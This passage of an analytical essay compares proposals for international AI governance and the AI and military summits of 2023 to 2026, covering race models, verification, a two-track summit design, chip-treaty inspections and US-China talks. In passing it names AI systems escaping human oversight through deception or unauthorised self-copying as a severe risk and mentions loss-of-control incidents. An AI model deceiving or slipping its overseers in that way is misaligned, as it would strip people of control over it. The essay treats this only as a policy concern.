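Other models depend on the same comparison. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that two countries will probably both speed up when the gains from being first exceed the risks they perceive. Cooperation becomes more stable when the risks look larger, though the countries may still race. Their RAND colleague Philip Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks that build up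 over time could create conditions for cooperation. In the game that *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses, two careful players do better than two reckless ones once the risk from reckless play can build up to more than about 13 per cent. Reckless play still looks better in each individual round, and a government that faces an election before a catastrophe has roughly the same incentive.

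It is hard to say whether leaders are becoming more afraid. Roussel and colleagues think they are, but most of their evidence about governments dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump scrapped his predecessor's order on AI safety soon after taking office in 2025. The incident channel that he and Xi agreed to in September 2026 is better evidence of growing fear, although it doesn't oblige either side to slow down.

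### Cheating and checking

In the same model, the state that is behind is the one most tempted to promise a pause and then race. Suppose the leading state would win an even contest 90 per cent of the time. It would pause, whatever its rival did, once losing control seemed about as bad as winning seemed good. The trailing state would keep racing until losing control seemed nearly four times as bad as winning seemed good, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Between those two levels of fear, the leader pauses while its rival tries to overtake it. Americans who believe their country is ahead therefore have some reason to distrust Chinese support for a pause, even if both governments fear losing control.

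Dodge and Hochberg object that limits on AI are almost impossible to verify. This objection would apply to a pause too, and people who favour cooperation disagree about how strong it is. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI, and think outsiders could detect it from its energy use, supply chains and researchers. Abiri thinks work inside commercial clouds would be extraordinarily difficult to monitor. He is probably closer to the truth as long as the most advanced work is done by companies whose data centres also serve ordinary customers.

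This objection is much stronger against a treaty that stops development than against the modest steps a summit could take sooner. MacCarthy and Schonander want officials to compare ways of testing whether a model helps people make biological or chemical weapons. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring and inspection techniques during the cold war. If China accepted an American test and never used it, the United States would have lost very little, unless the test revealed how to do harm. That is a concern in biology, so some tests would have to stay secret.

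### Countries that buy AI

Most governments are affected by the rivalry between Washington and Beijing but have little say in it. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue on their behalf in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution. "Global Majority" refers to the countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, where most of the world's people live. Wiaterek and colleagues worry that a few dominant powers will write the rules for AI in exclusive meetings, while the harm falls hardest on states with the least money to absorb it.

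Their best example is Costa Rica, where a ransomware attack hit more than twenty government agencies in 2022. The government declared a national emergency, and the attack cost the country about 2.4 per cent of a year's GDP. AI could make such attacks more frequent and more severe. (They also say that cybercrime cost African nations 10 per cent of GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021. Those two figures can't both be right, since African economies together produce trillions of dollars a year.)

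Rules that suit the countries that build AI may miss weaknesses elsewhere. Wiaterek and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, citing the Bataan plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated. They blame such failures on neglect of local problems, like a shortage of engineers or environmental hazards. They think the International Atomic Energy Agency does better because it includes safety standards in its help with training and infrastructure.

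Wiaterek and colleagues think that poorer countries need access to AI as well as safety, because people adopt a technology when they trust it. Kenyans took up the mobile payment service M-PESA partly because its security reassured them. Wiaterek and colleagues also complain that the 2025 Africa summit in Kigali paid comparatively little attention to systemic risk. Their position combines the development and shared-risk framings, and it conflicts mainly with a summit that only a few powers control.

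Richer countries that import AI have a similar complaint. According to Computer Weekly, the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle says that talk of an arms race makes a middle power's own interest in AI look like choosing a side. Harding wants such countries, perhaps Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, to form a coalition and bargain with what each has, such as Canada's minerals or India's huge number of users.

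Great powers also use the language of development. At Bletchley a Chinese official, Wu Zhaohui, said that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and earlier in 2023 China's ambassador to the UN had accused an unnamed developed country of obstructing other countries' technology, as Abiri recounts. China wants the United States to loosen its controls on Chinese companies. A poorer country that supports the same principle could gain nothing from Chinese firms getting the chips.

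Broad agendas also tend to produce vague texts. A declaration that a hundred governments will sign has to be acceptable to all of them, and each new subject gives another government a reason to weaken it. Breadth is not the only cause, though. The Bletchley summit had a narrow agenda, and its declaration's 28 signatories still committed only to meeting again. A shorter agenda doesn't help much when the strongest countries don't want binding limits.

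Having many countries at a summit is more of a problem for technical work. Only a few countries have companies that build frontier models, so a meeting of all countries is a poor place to work out how to test those models. It is a much better place to agree on how governments should warn each other about a cyberattack in progress, or who should pay for the engineers who repair a ministry's computers afterwards, because Costa Rica could contribute as much to that discussion as the United States.

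## Proposals in between, and the rejection of global governance

Splitting the summit into two parts, with different people invited to each, could combine technical work among a few governments with wider talks among many. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), published shortly before the Paris summit, sets out this proposal in detail. Its thirty authors include Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit, and three scholars at Chinese institutes, though not all thirty endorse every recommendation.

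### A summit in two tracks

Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as today's best. It would address risks that cross borders, ways to bring national rules closer together, and "other geostrategic topics". A core group of governments would take part, with the leading AI companies as observers. Governments would qualify on criteria such as AI capabilities, pool of experts, AI rules, and legal authority over a company that builds state-of-the-art systems. Velasco and colleagues suggest sixteen likely members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

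Track 2 would cover what advanced AI could do for the public and how it might change society. The host would invite a much wider set of countries, and the core group could suggest others.

A committee of Track 1 members would set the Track 1 agenda and maintain a multi-year plan, while the host would set the Track 2 agenda. Each host would also join a *troika*, a working group of the previous, current and next hosts. This is modelled on the European Union, where three successive presidencies share an 18-month programme. For Geneva in 2027, the troika would be India, Switzerland and whichever country hosts in 2028. The aim is to keep promises made at one summit on the agenda at the next, even if the new host has other priorities. But each host would keep the final say over its own summit's outcomes, so a host with little interest in Track 1 could still neglect it.

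The design settles the argument about breadth, because governments that want to discuss access to AI would no longer compete with those that want to discuss its dangers for meeting time or space in the same declaration. It does much less about national security, because the United States and China would both be in Track 1 and would continue their quarrel there.

It also creates a dispute over who gets into Track 1. The suggested list leaves out thirteen of the 28 participants Britain invited to Bletchley, including all those from Africa and Latin America. Kenya is missing even though it belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Only Track 1 countries could bid to host, and hosting would rotate between regions, so with this list Africa and Latin America would have no candidates when their turns came. Switzerland isn't on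 the list either, so it could not have bid for the 2027 summit.

The list is only a suggestion, but any list short enough to be useful will offend somebody. Velasco and colleagues recognise that fair criteria are hard to agree on and that a few powerful countries might dominate a fixed club. A government could also lobby for criteria that exclude a rival. Still, arguing about membership every few years is probably better than arguing about the whole subject of the meeting every time the host changes.

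### If security is off the agenda

Governments could also try to avoid the quarrel by leaving security out. The UN partly did this when it confined its Global Dialogue to the non-military domain. The week before the first session, the internet policy specialist Konstantinos Komaitis argued against going further. In *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* (2026), he writes that governments now think about AI largely in terms of military uses, cyber defence, the security of frontier models and supply chains, and that they will discuss these subjects elsewhere if a forum ignores them. His example is the June order that forced Anthropic to withdraw its models.

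Komaitis thinks it would be just as bad for the talks to cover only security. Governments would share less, technical cooperation would shrink, and the talks would turn into bargaining between blocs. He would prefer that governments aim for *interoperability*, meaning national rules that differ but remain compatible enough for trade and joint research. He also warns against treating developing countries as prizes in the US-China contest. Many of these countries are asking where they will get computing power, or whether models will work in their languages.

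Events since then fit his warning about security. In November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and discussed the military use of AI without the other governments that had gone to Geneva. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". But this doesn't show that they discussed the subject separately because of the UN's narrow remit. The two leaders had already met in May, before the Dialogue's first session, and they would hardly have negotiated about weapons in front of the other delegations.

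Komaitis's historical example has a similar problem. He cites the 1985 Geneva meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, whose countries deeply distrusted each other, as evidence that talks need not wait for trust. That is a good reason for rivals to start talking early, but a weaker argument for doing so at the UN, since only two governments took part in the Geneva meeting.

His argument is much stronger for countries other than the United States and China. Those two can always meet elsewhere, but if India or Germany worries about losing access to the models that protect its power grid, it needs a forum where it has a seat and security is on the agenda.

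### A coalition under American leadership

At a closed lunch with Trump and other leaders at the Evian summit on 17 June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led group of countries that would shape international rules and standards for AI. According to The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*, Amodei wanted the members to cooperate on *structured access* to frontier models, in which the supplier controls who may use a model and on what terms. He also wanted them to trade chips and critical components among themselves while excluding China, and to work together against cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

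Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing models and publish impartial analysis of their risks. InfoCom's *Οι επικεφαλής Anthropic, OpenAI και DeepMind ζητούν συνεργασία στην AI* (2026), a Greek account of the meeting, reports that Hassabis and Altman wanted the United States to lead the testing forum and a technical standards body. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the Americans could lead. But the lunch produced no binding commitments, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026).

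The coalition would share AI technology among its members and contain its spread beyond them. Allies could regain access to American models, and China would face joint rules instead of purely American ones. The main difference from the two-track summit is that China would take part in Track 1 of the summit but would not belong to the coalition. Democracies would probably agree on tests more easily without China, but they would have more trouble persuading Chinese companies to use those tests or to stop publishing the weights of dangerous models. Stopping that publication was among the things Hendrycks and colleagues most wanted from an international agreement.

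On the day of the lunch, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for an alternative, a global AI cooperation organisation open to all countries, according to Quartz (2026). If both bodies were created, poorer countries would face the recruitment contest that Komaitis warned about.

Membership might not reassure the allies either. InfoCom reports that Narendra Modi told the meeting that democracies need access to AI models to protect critical infrastructure. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, said the leaders had discussed how countries could secure an AI supply chain they control. A coalition would satisfy Modi only if the United States promised not to cut members off. It would do little to address Mensch's concern, because members would still depend on American suppliers.

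### Inspectors and a chip treaty

Other proposals would admit countries based on how they behave, regardless of their alliances. The obvious model is nuclear governance. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits who may have nuclear weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes AI versions of both. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, also co-wrote the two-track proposal.

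His scheme starts with national regulation. A company would have to notify its government before any training run above a threshold, initially 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which only the largest models reach. Later the government might require a risk assessment, better protection for the model's weights, reports on how data centres are used, and eventually permission to release the model. An International AI Agency would then monitor these national systems, promote research and share the benefits of AI.

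A "Secure Chips Agreement" would give countries a reason to join, because those whose regulations the agency had not certified could not import the most advanced AI chips. A registry would list each chip's unique number and location, and auditors would check chips at random to confirm they were where the registry listed them. Finally, the United States and its allies would move their largest training runs into one joint project, and later seek agreements with adversaries.

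Belfield thinks this is feasible because so few companies are involved. Each type of dual-use equipment that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three firms. Regulators would need to watch only five to ten AI companies. Their sites would be hard to hide, because a leading training run in 2030 might use 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

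He also discusses a check that addresses the complaint that inspectors would learn commercial secrets. An auditor would send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run, and the auditor would see nothing of the work itself. However, a chip serving ordinary customers would be busy too, and auditors would still need honest reports from data centres to tell the two apart. The check therefore makes inspection less intrusive but does not fully answer Dodge and Hochberg's objection about verification.

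The scheme also depends on two conditions that may not last. Belfield assumes the best models will keep needing vastly more computing power, and says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, changed that. The offer of chips works only while buyers can't get good ones elsewhere. China would have little reason to accept inspectors in return for American chips once its own were good enough.

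Politics has moved against Belfield's plan since he wrote it in September 2024. At that time, American companies had to report their largest training runs under an order that Trump later scrapped, and Belfield expected the AI summits to coordinate the testing. His chip agreement would in principle let China qualify by accepting inspection, but the Trump administration has shown no sign of wanting that. In November, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff.

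### What the US government rejects

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In the speech, published as *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He argued that it would also favour the biggest companies, so politicians should ask who would benefit when one of them requests safety rules. He still called for "international regulatory regimes" that encourage AI instead of strangling it, and promised to work with allies to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries.

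A year later, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, took a harder line in New Delhi. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that AI governance has to be local because people in different countries have different needs. He also argued that international bodies bring bureaucracy and central control, which make tyrannical uses of AI more likely, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts out poorer countries. He pointed to nuclear power, which he thinks could have brought abundance if fear had not led countries to abandon it.

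Kratsios offered countries "sovereign AI" instead. They would buy American technology, run it within their borders and write their own rules for it. The United States would help with financing and send technically skilled volunteers abroad through the Peace Corps. This is the development framing, except that each country would deal directly with the United States rather than through a common forum.

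Kratsios has a fair point about access, which Wiaterek and colleagues also want for poorer countries. But they think safety helps people adopt AI, and Kratsios partly agrees. He said a lack of trust was one of the two main obstacles to adoption in America, and that earning trust required rules to protect the public. So he objects to who writes the rules. He was also willing to accept a common text if it was not binding. Brookings noted that the United States endorsed the non-binding Delhi Declaration at the same summit, after staying out of the Paris statement.

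The June order made his offer harder to sell, at least for models that run on American companies' servers.

Trump repeated the position on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), he told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it. He also said that AI had some bad elements that governments had to manage very carefully. He met Xi the same day. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House had said that the dialogue the two leaders set up in September would meet by November.

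The effort to contain China continued nonetheless. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times.

Rejecting global rules while negotiating with Xi is more consistent than it sounds. A global regulator could bind American companies or side with other governments against Washington. A hotline can't do either, and the United States can stop using it at any time. The administration will even discuss common standards if it leads the work. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that Trump and his senior officials talked at Evian about an American-led effort to coordinate them. (The heads of the companies at that lunch were asking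 for standards, which is the sort of request that Vance had told governments to distrust.)

The position has gaps. Without inspectors, neither side can check that a human takes part in the other's military decisions. A channel between two governments also can't stop a company in a third country from releasing a dangerous model. To prevent that, Washington would need help from other governments, or controls strong enough to stop the company from building the model.

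### Three questions that divide these positions

Commentators disagree about whether putting security first produces agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues think that fear can lead rivals to negotiate, while Abiri thinks that fear makes each of them refuse binding limits. American policy gives some support to both views, since Trump will negotiate about AI with Xi but refuses any wider regulation. Komaitis expects talks to fail if governments leave security out or discuss only security.

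Belfield's agency needs containment to hold, because it offers chips in return for inspection. The coalition needs it too, since it would attract members only while it had something they couldn't easily get from China. The Trump administration is counting on controls to preserve the American lead. The two-track summit depends on containment least, because China would already be a member, though the list of Track 1 countries would need updating as others caught up.

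A state that excludes others from its technology may lose customers, push allies to build their own systems and provoke retaliation. At Evian, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that nobody would pay for American AI if they feared that Washington could switch it off, according to The Indian Express. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A government might reasonably accept these consequences to stay ahead by several years, but it would be foolish to accept them for a few weeks.

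## What the summits of 2023 to 2026 agreed under each framing

Since 2023 governments have held some AI meetings that led with security and others that did not, which provides some evidence on whether putting security first helps them agree. The AI summits dealt almost entirely with civil uses. A separate series, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), dealt only with defence and brought together many of the same countries. In 2026 the UN and the leaders of the United States and China added their own forums.

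The table lists the main meetings in date order. It gives each meeting the framing that fits most of its agenda, since hardly any host kept to just one.

| Meeting | Framing | Security in the text | Endorsers | US | China | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague (REAIM), Feb 2023 | National security | Whole subject | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes | Call to action |
| Bletchley, Nov 2023 | Shared risk | Cyber and biological misuse | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Safety institutes, scientific report |
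| Seoul AI summit, May 2024 | Shared risk | Chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | Yes | No | Company commitments, network of institutes |
| Seoul (REAIM), Sept 2024 | National security | Whole subject | 61 countries | Yes | No | Blueprint for action |
| Paris, Feb 2025 | Development | Civil uses only | 61 countries and regional blocs | No | Yes | Public-interest AI platform, observatories |
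| A Coruña (REAIM), Feb 2026 | National security | Whole subject | 35 of 85 countries | No | No | Voluntary principles |
| New Delhi, Feb 2026 | Development | General wish for secure AI | 88 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Voluntary sharing schemes |
| UN Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | Development, shared risk | Non-military only | 163 delegations, nothing to sign | – | – | Co-chairs' summary |
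| Trump and Xi, Washington, Sept 2026 | Shared risk | Serious AI incidents | Two governments | Yes | Yes | Dialogue, incident channel |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, Nov 2026 | National security | Human part in military decisions | Two governments, by word of mouth | Yes | Yes | No written text |

A long list of endorsers is weak evidence of success, because a text with no commitments is easy to sign. Better evidence comes from what each host left out to get the signatures and what anyone did afterwards.

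### Bletchley left out the rivals

The Bletchley summit is the best case for the shared-risk framing, since the United States and China both endorsed a text about catastrophic danger. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anybody intends it. The signatories were especially worried about cyber security and biotechnology. The words "national security" and "military" don't appear in the text.

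The discussions at Bletchley had the same gap, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank's commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS. Talk of cyberattacks seemed to cover only criminals and other non-state groups. In Washington, much of the worry about AI and cyber security concerned China, particularly industrial espionage and the theft of secrets from AI laboratories. But the British had gone to some trouble to invite China, and an argument about Chinese hacking would have wrecked the meeting. Frank expected biology to be an easier subject, because every country at Bletchley belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, but he thought the politeness over cyber security might not last.

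The Bletchley governments agreed about security as common protection but did not address security as one state's advantage over others. That was a sensible way to get a declaration, but we can't infer from it whether rivals will agree on the subjects that divide them.

The declaration promised very little. Even its commitment to another meeting was loosely worded ("We look forward to meeting again in 2024"). The useful results came from what Britain did around the summit. According to a government statement published by the UK Parliament, Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to test models, which it described as the world's first, and commissioned a "State of the Science" report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The United States announced its own institute the same week. Bengio's group published an interim report in time for Seoul and the full one shortly before Paris. More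 than a hundred people took part.

Frank also records that delegates resolved to define a set of decisions that nobody should hand over to an AI system. The idea came back three years later in Shenzhen, in a much narrower form.

The tight agenda drew criticism in London. Most of the civil society groups in the city for the summit were not invited to Bletchley, so they met separately at the British Library. Many of them cared more about biased algorithms and lost jobs than about rogue AI. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, took their side in a speech on the summit's first day, asking whether it isn't "existential for him" when a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his healthcare plan.

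### Seoul got more detail and fewer signatures

Leaders of ten countries (the G7, Australia, Singapore and South Korea) and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has both texts, and China signed neither. China did not rule out taking part in future, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, and it later signed in Paris.

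The ministers were more specific about danger than anyone had been at Bletchley. They counted a risk as severe if a model could meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or could escape human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. They cited the treaties against such weapons and Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep them from non-state groups. The dangers they described again came from terrorists and AI systems, not from states.

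They also planned to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before Paris. The Paris statement contains no thresholds. France had changed the summit's focus by then, and nobody was responsible for reminding it of the plan. The troika in the two-track proposal is meant to prevent this sort of lapse.

The leaders at Seoul had more success with a second plan, for their safety institutes to work together. In November 2024 the American government launched an international network of the institutes in San Francisco. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, credit the United States with promoting the network and with joint testing of frontier models. China was not a member, so the two countries with the strongest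 models still did not test models together.

### How many companies kept their promises

Seoul's most concrete result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed and four more joined later. Each company promised to assess its models for severe risks, decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and publish a framework explaining this before the Paris summit. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

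The score depends on when one counts. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, cites a civil society tracker released after the deadline of 10 February 2025. Of the original sixteen companies, six had fully kept the commitments, four had partly kept them and six had fallen short. By December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models.)

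*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that all three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, were among the eight that had not published a framework. But five of the seventeen other companies had not published one either. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these include the American company Inflection AI and the French company Mistral, even though France hosted the summit at which the frameworks were due. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Chinese companies also have a separate set of domestic commitments that mirrors the Seoul ones, according to a Carnegie Endowment article that METR lists.

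*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries like aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The researchers accept that this is a harsh standard for such a young industry. But a company that copied the best practice of each of its rivals would have scored 54 per cent, so most could have done much better with practices already in use.

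The frameworks are weakest on commitments that would hurt a company to keep. Most use phrases like "may consider" for big decisions such as pausing development, and don't make clear who can say no. Several companies measure their risks relative to what competitors have released, which would let the whole industry's standards slip together. By METR's count, only eight of the twelve frameworks set any conditions for halting development, so eight of the twenty companies that promised in Seoul to stop if necessary had published the circumstances in which they would.

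Three of the twelve companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had frameworks, which the Seoul summit used as its model. The summit spread the practice to the other nine and gave legislators something to build on. The EU's code of practice for the largest models now requires signatories to give regulators a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

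Five of the biggest companies published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The prospect of enforcement seems to have prompted them to do so. The index still found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

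### Paris lost two signatures for different reasons

Britain had capped the Bletchley summit at 100 people. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, and Emmanuel Macron wanted them to talk about opportunity, according to Laura Caroli's *France's AI Action Summit* (CSIS). The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers access to AI, jobs, energy and competition, and a note at the top limits it to civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Nine governments launched a platform to support public-interest AI, and the signatories agreed to set up observatories to study AI's effects on work. France also announced a foundation, Current AI, with an endowment of $400 million.

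China signed, unsurprisingly, since the text favours open models, help for poorer countries and a bigger role for the UN, all of which China was already recommending internationally.

The American government didn't publish a detailed list of objections. According to CSIS, it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In his speech, JD Vance raised security as a reason to keep technology away from rivals, but he did not ask for a stronger paragraph on security in the communiqué. In the extract Grabien published as *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their armed forces and spies, and said his government would "block such efforts, full stop".

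Britain gave its reasons in a written answer to parliament two weeks after the summit. In that answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Vallance (2025) complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on harder questions about "national security and the challenge AI poses to it". Five months later, another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

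News reports usually shortened the complaint to "national security" alone, but Britain also wanted the statement to be clearer about global governance, whereas the Americans wanted less global governance. The last few words of the complaint suggest that the government was more worried about what AI could do to it than about protecting a lead. Vallance was asked whether Britain would suggest any amendments and didn't offer one, so nobody outside government knows what text would have satisfied it.

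The British account warrants a little scepticism. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that Paris also produced a text on military AI, which neither the United States nor Britain signed. Britain may have thought it a bad text. A promise to restrain one's own weapons also differs from an agreement to test models for dangerous abilities, which is probably nearer to what Britain had in mind. And Britain did sign an agreement on cyber security at the same summit, as Twycross pointed out. Still, a wish to stay close to Washington in the first weeks of a new administration would explain the refusal just as well, and a minister was unlikely to say so in a parliamentary answer.

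People who put shared risks first were unhappy with Paris too. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Some European officials told CSIS they were thinking of asking for no more summits.

### The institutes change their names

Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or to commit cyberattacks and fraud, and would not deal with bias or free speech. This was consistent with the reason Britain gave for its decision on the Paris statement, and makes that reason more believable. Much of the institute's work stayed the same. It still studies loss of control, and one of the summer 2026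 loss-of-control incidents happened there.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name has neither "safety" nor "security" in it, but the centre kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Its new jobs included assessing the AI systems of America's adversaries and guarding against foreign regulation of American technology.

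That is a bigger change than the British one. Leaders at the Seoul summit had pictured the body as a partner in an open scientific network, but it now had a part in the competition with China. Other members continued to compare test methods with it, though at the end of 2025 the network replaced "safety institutes" in its name with measurement and evaluation. It is unclear whether a Chinese laboratory would ever give its test results to such a centre.

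### New Delhi asked for less and got everyone

In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, and two international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It was the first AI summit declaration since Bletchley that both the United States and China had endorsed. India won their support with a development agenda and a set of voluntary schemes, including a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources and a shared collection of tools for making AI trustworthy. Countries could choose which schemes to join.

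The United States signed the declaration even though Michael Kratsios rejected global governance at the same summit, which shows how little it required of the signatories. The declaration calls for secure and robust AI, which nobody would oppose, and lets each government decide what "secure" and "robust" mean.

It is too soon to say whether the schemes will help anyone. A shared library of tools could be quite valuable to a ministry with two engineers, even without a binding commitment. But the New Delhi summit gave no evidence that rivals can agree on limits.

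### Summits where security was the subject

REAIM is the closest thing to a regular summit on AI and national security. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a short call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a longer "Blueprint for Action". China attended but didn't endorse it. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present backed the final text, and neither the United States nor China did. None of the three documents is binding.

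The military summits lost signatures while the civil ones gained them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, since they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while an adversary remained unrestricted. That fits Abiri's view that fear makes each great power refuse limits.

Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly reply that they want a few rivals to bargain over specific threats, backed by inspections, whereas REAIM invites 85 governments to endorse principles for good behaviour. Defence ministries set REAIM's agenda, which makes it a kind of national security meeting, but its texts are about restraint. Its decline is a reason to doubt large security summits, but much weaker evidence against private talks between two governments.

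One good example of such a talk is the meeting between Xi and Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, two months after China declined the Seoul blueprint. They agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The agreement required little trust, because neither government wanted a computer to start a nuclear war.

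### The talks of 2026

The UN's July Dialogue had the widest membership and covered security most narrowly. The Security Council can discuss military matters, and it took up AI again in September, after first doing so in 2023 under a British presidency. But the United States and China each have a veto, so the Council can pass nothing on AI that either strongly opposes.

The US and Chinese governments negotiated directly with each other. At the Beijing summit in May, they agreed to hold AI talks on managing the risks of frontier models and keeping dangerous abilities from non-state groups, according to AI Central's August newsletter article *Tug-of-War*. CNA's *US-China AI race* reported that at a meeting in New York on 20 September, American officials proposed that each side notify the other of serious AI incidents. Within days, Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the notification channel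 in Washington.

In the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), published a week before the Washington meeting, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought a formal agreement might be "near impossible". She said the leaders needed only to acknowledge that AI endangered both countries. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objected that any Chinese promise would be worthless: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". The outcome more or less satisfied both, because a government can answer a hotline without trusting the caller and discloses only what it chooses to report.

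A much larger proposal failed the same month. Amodei had published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down, under the slogan "Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly endorsed it, according to *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times. But Amodei had paired the slowdown with tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. China's foreign ministry dismissed this as fearmongering. Trump wasn't interested either, posting that he wanted AI "exactly where it is".

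Beijing's reaction is not hard to understand. A pause that freezes the other side's lead in place is a bad deal for whoever is behind, and Roussel and colleagues' model gives the same result. The proposal tried to combine shared risk with containment, and the containment half gave China a reason to reject the whole thing. (China might have refused a plain slowdown as well. David Sacks said that it already had.)

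The incident channel still needs a definition of an incident. Zeng and colleagues, using OECD data, count about 400 documented AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. The total includes security failures, but also privacy and human rights cases that don't call for a presidential hotline. Governments would most want to hide the serious cases, particularly if their own spies or laboratories were responsible. The exchange of testing practice that Scott Bessent described in November might be more useful than the warnings, because it doesn't require any government to admit to an incident.

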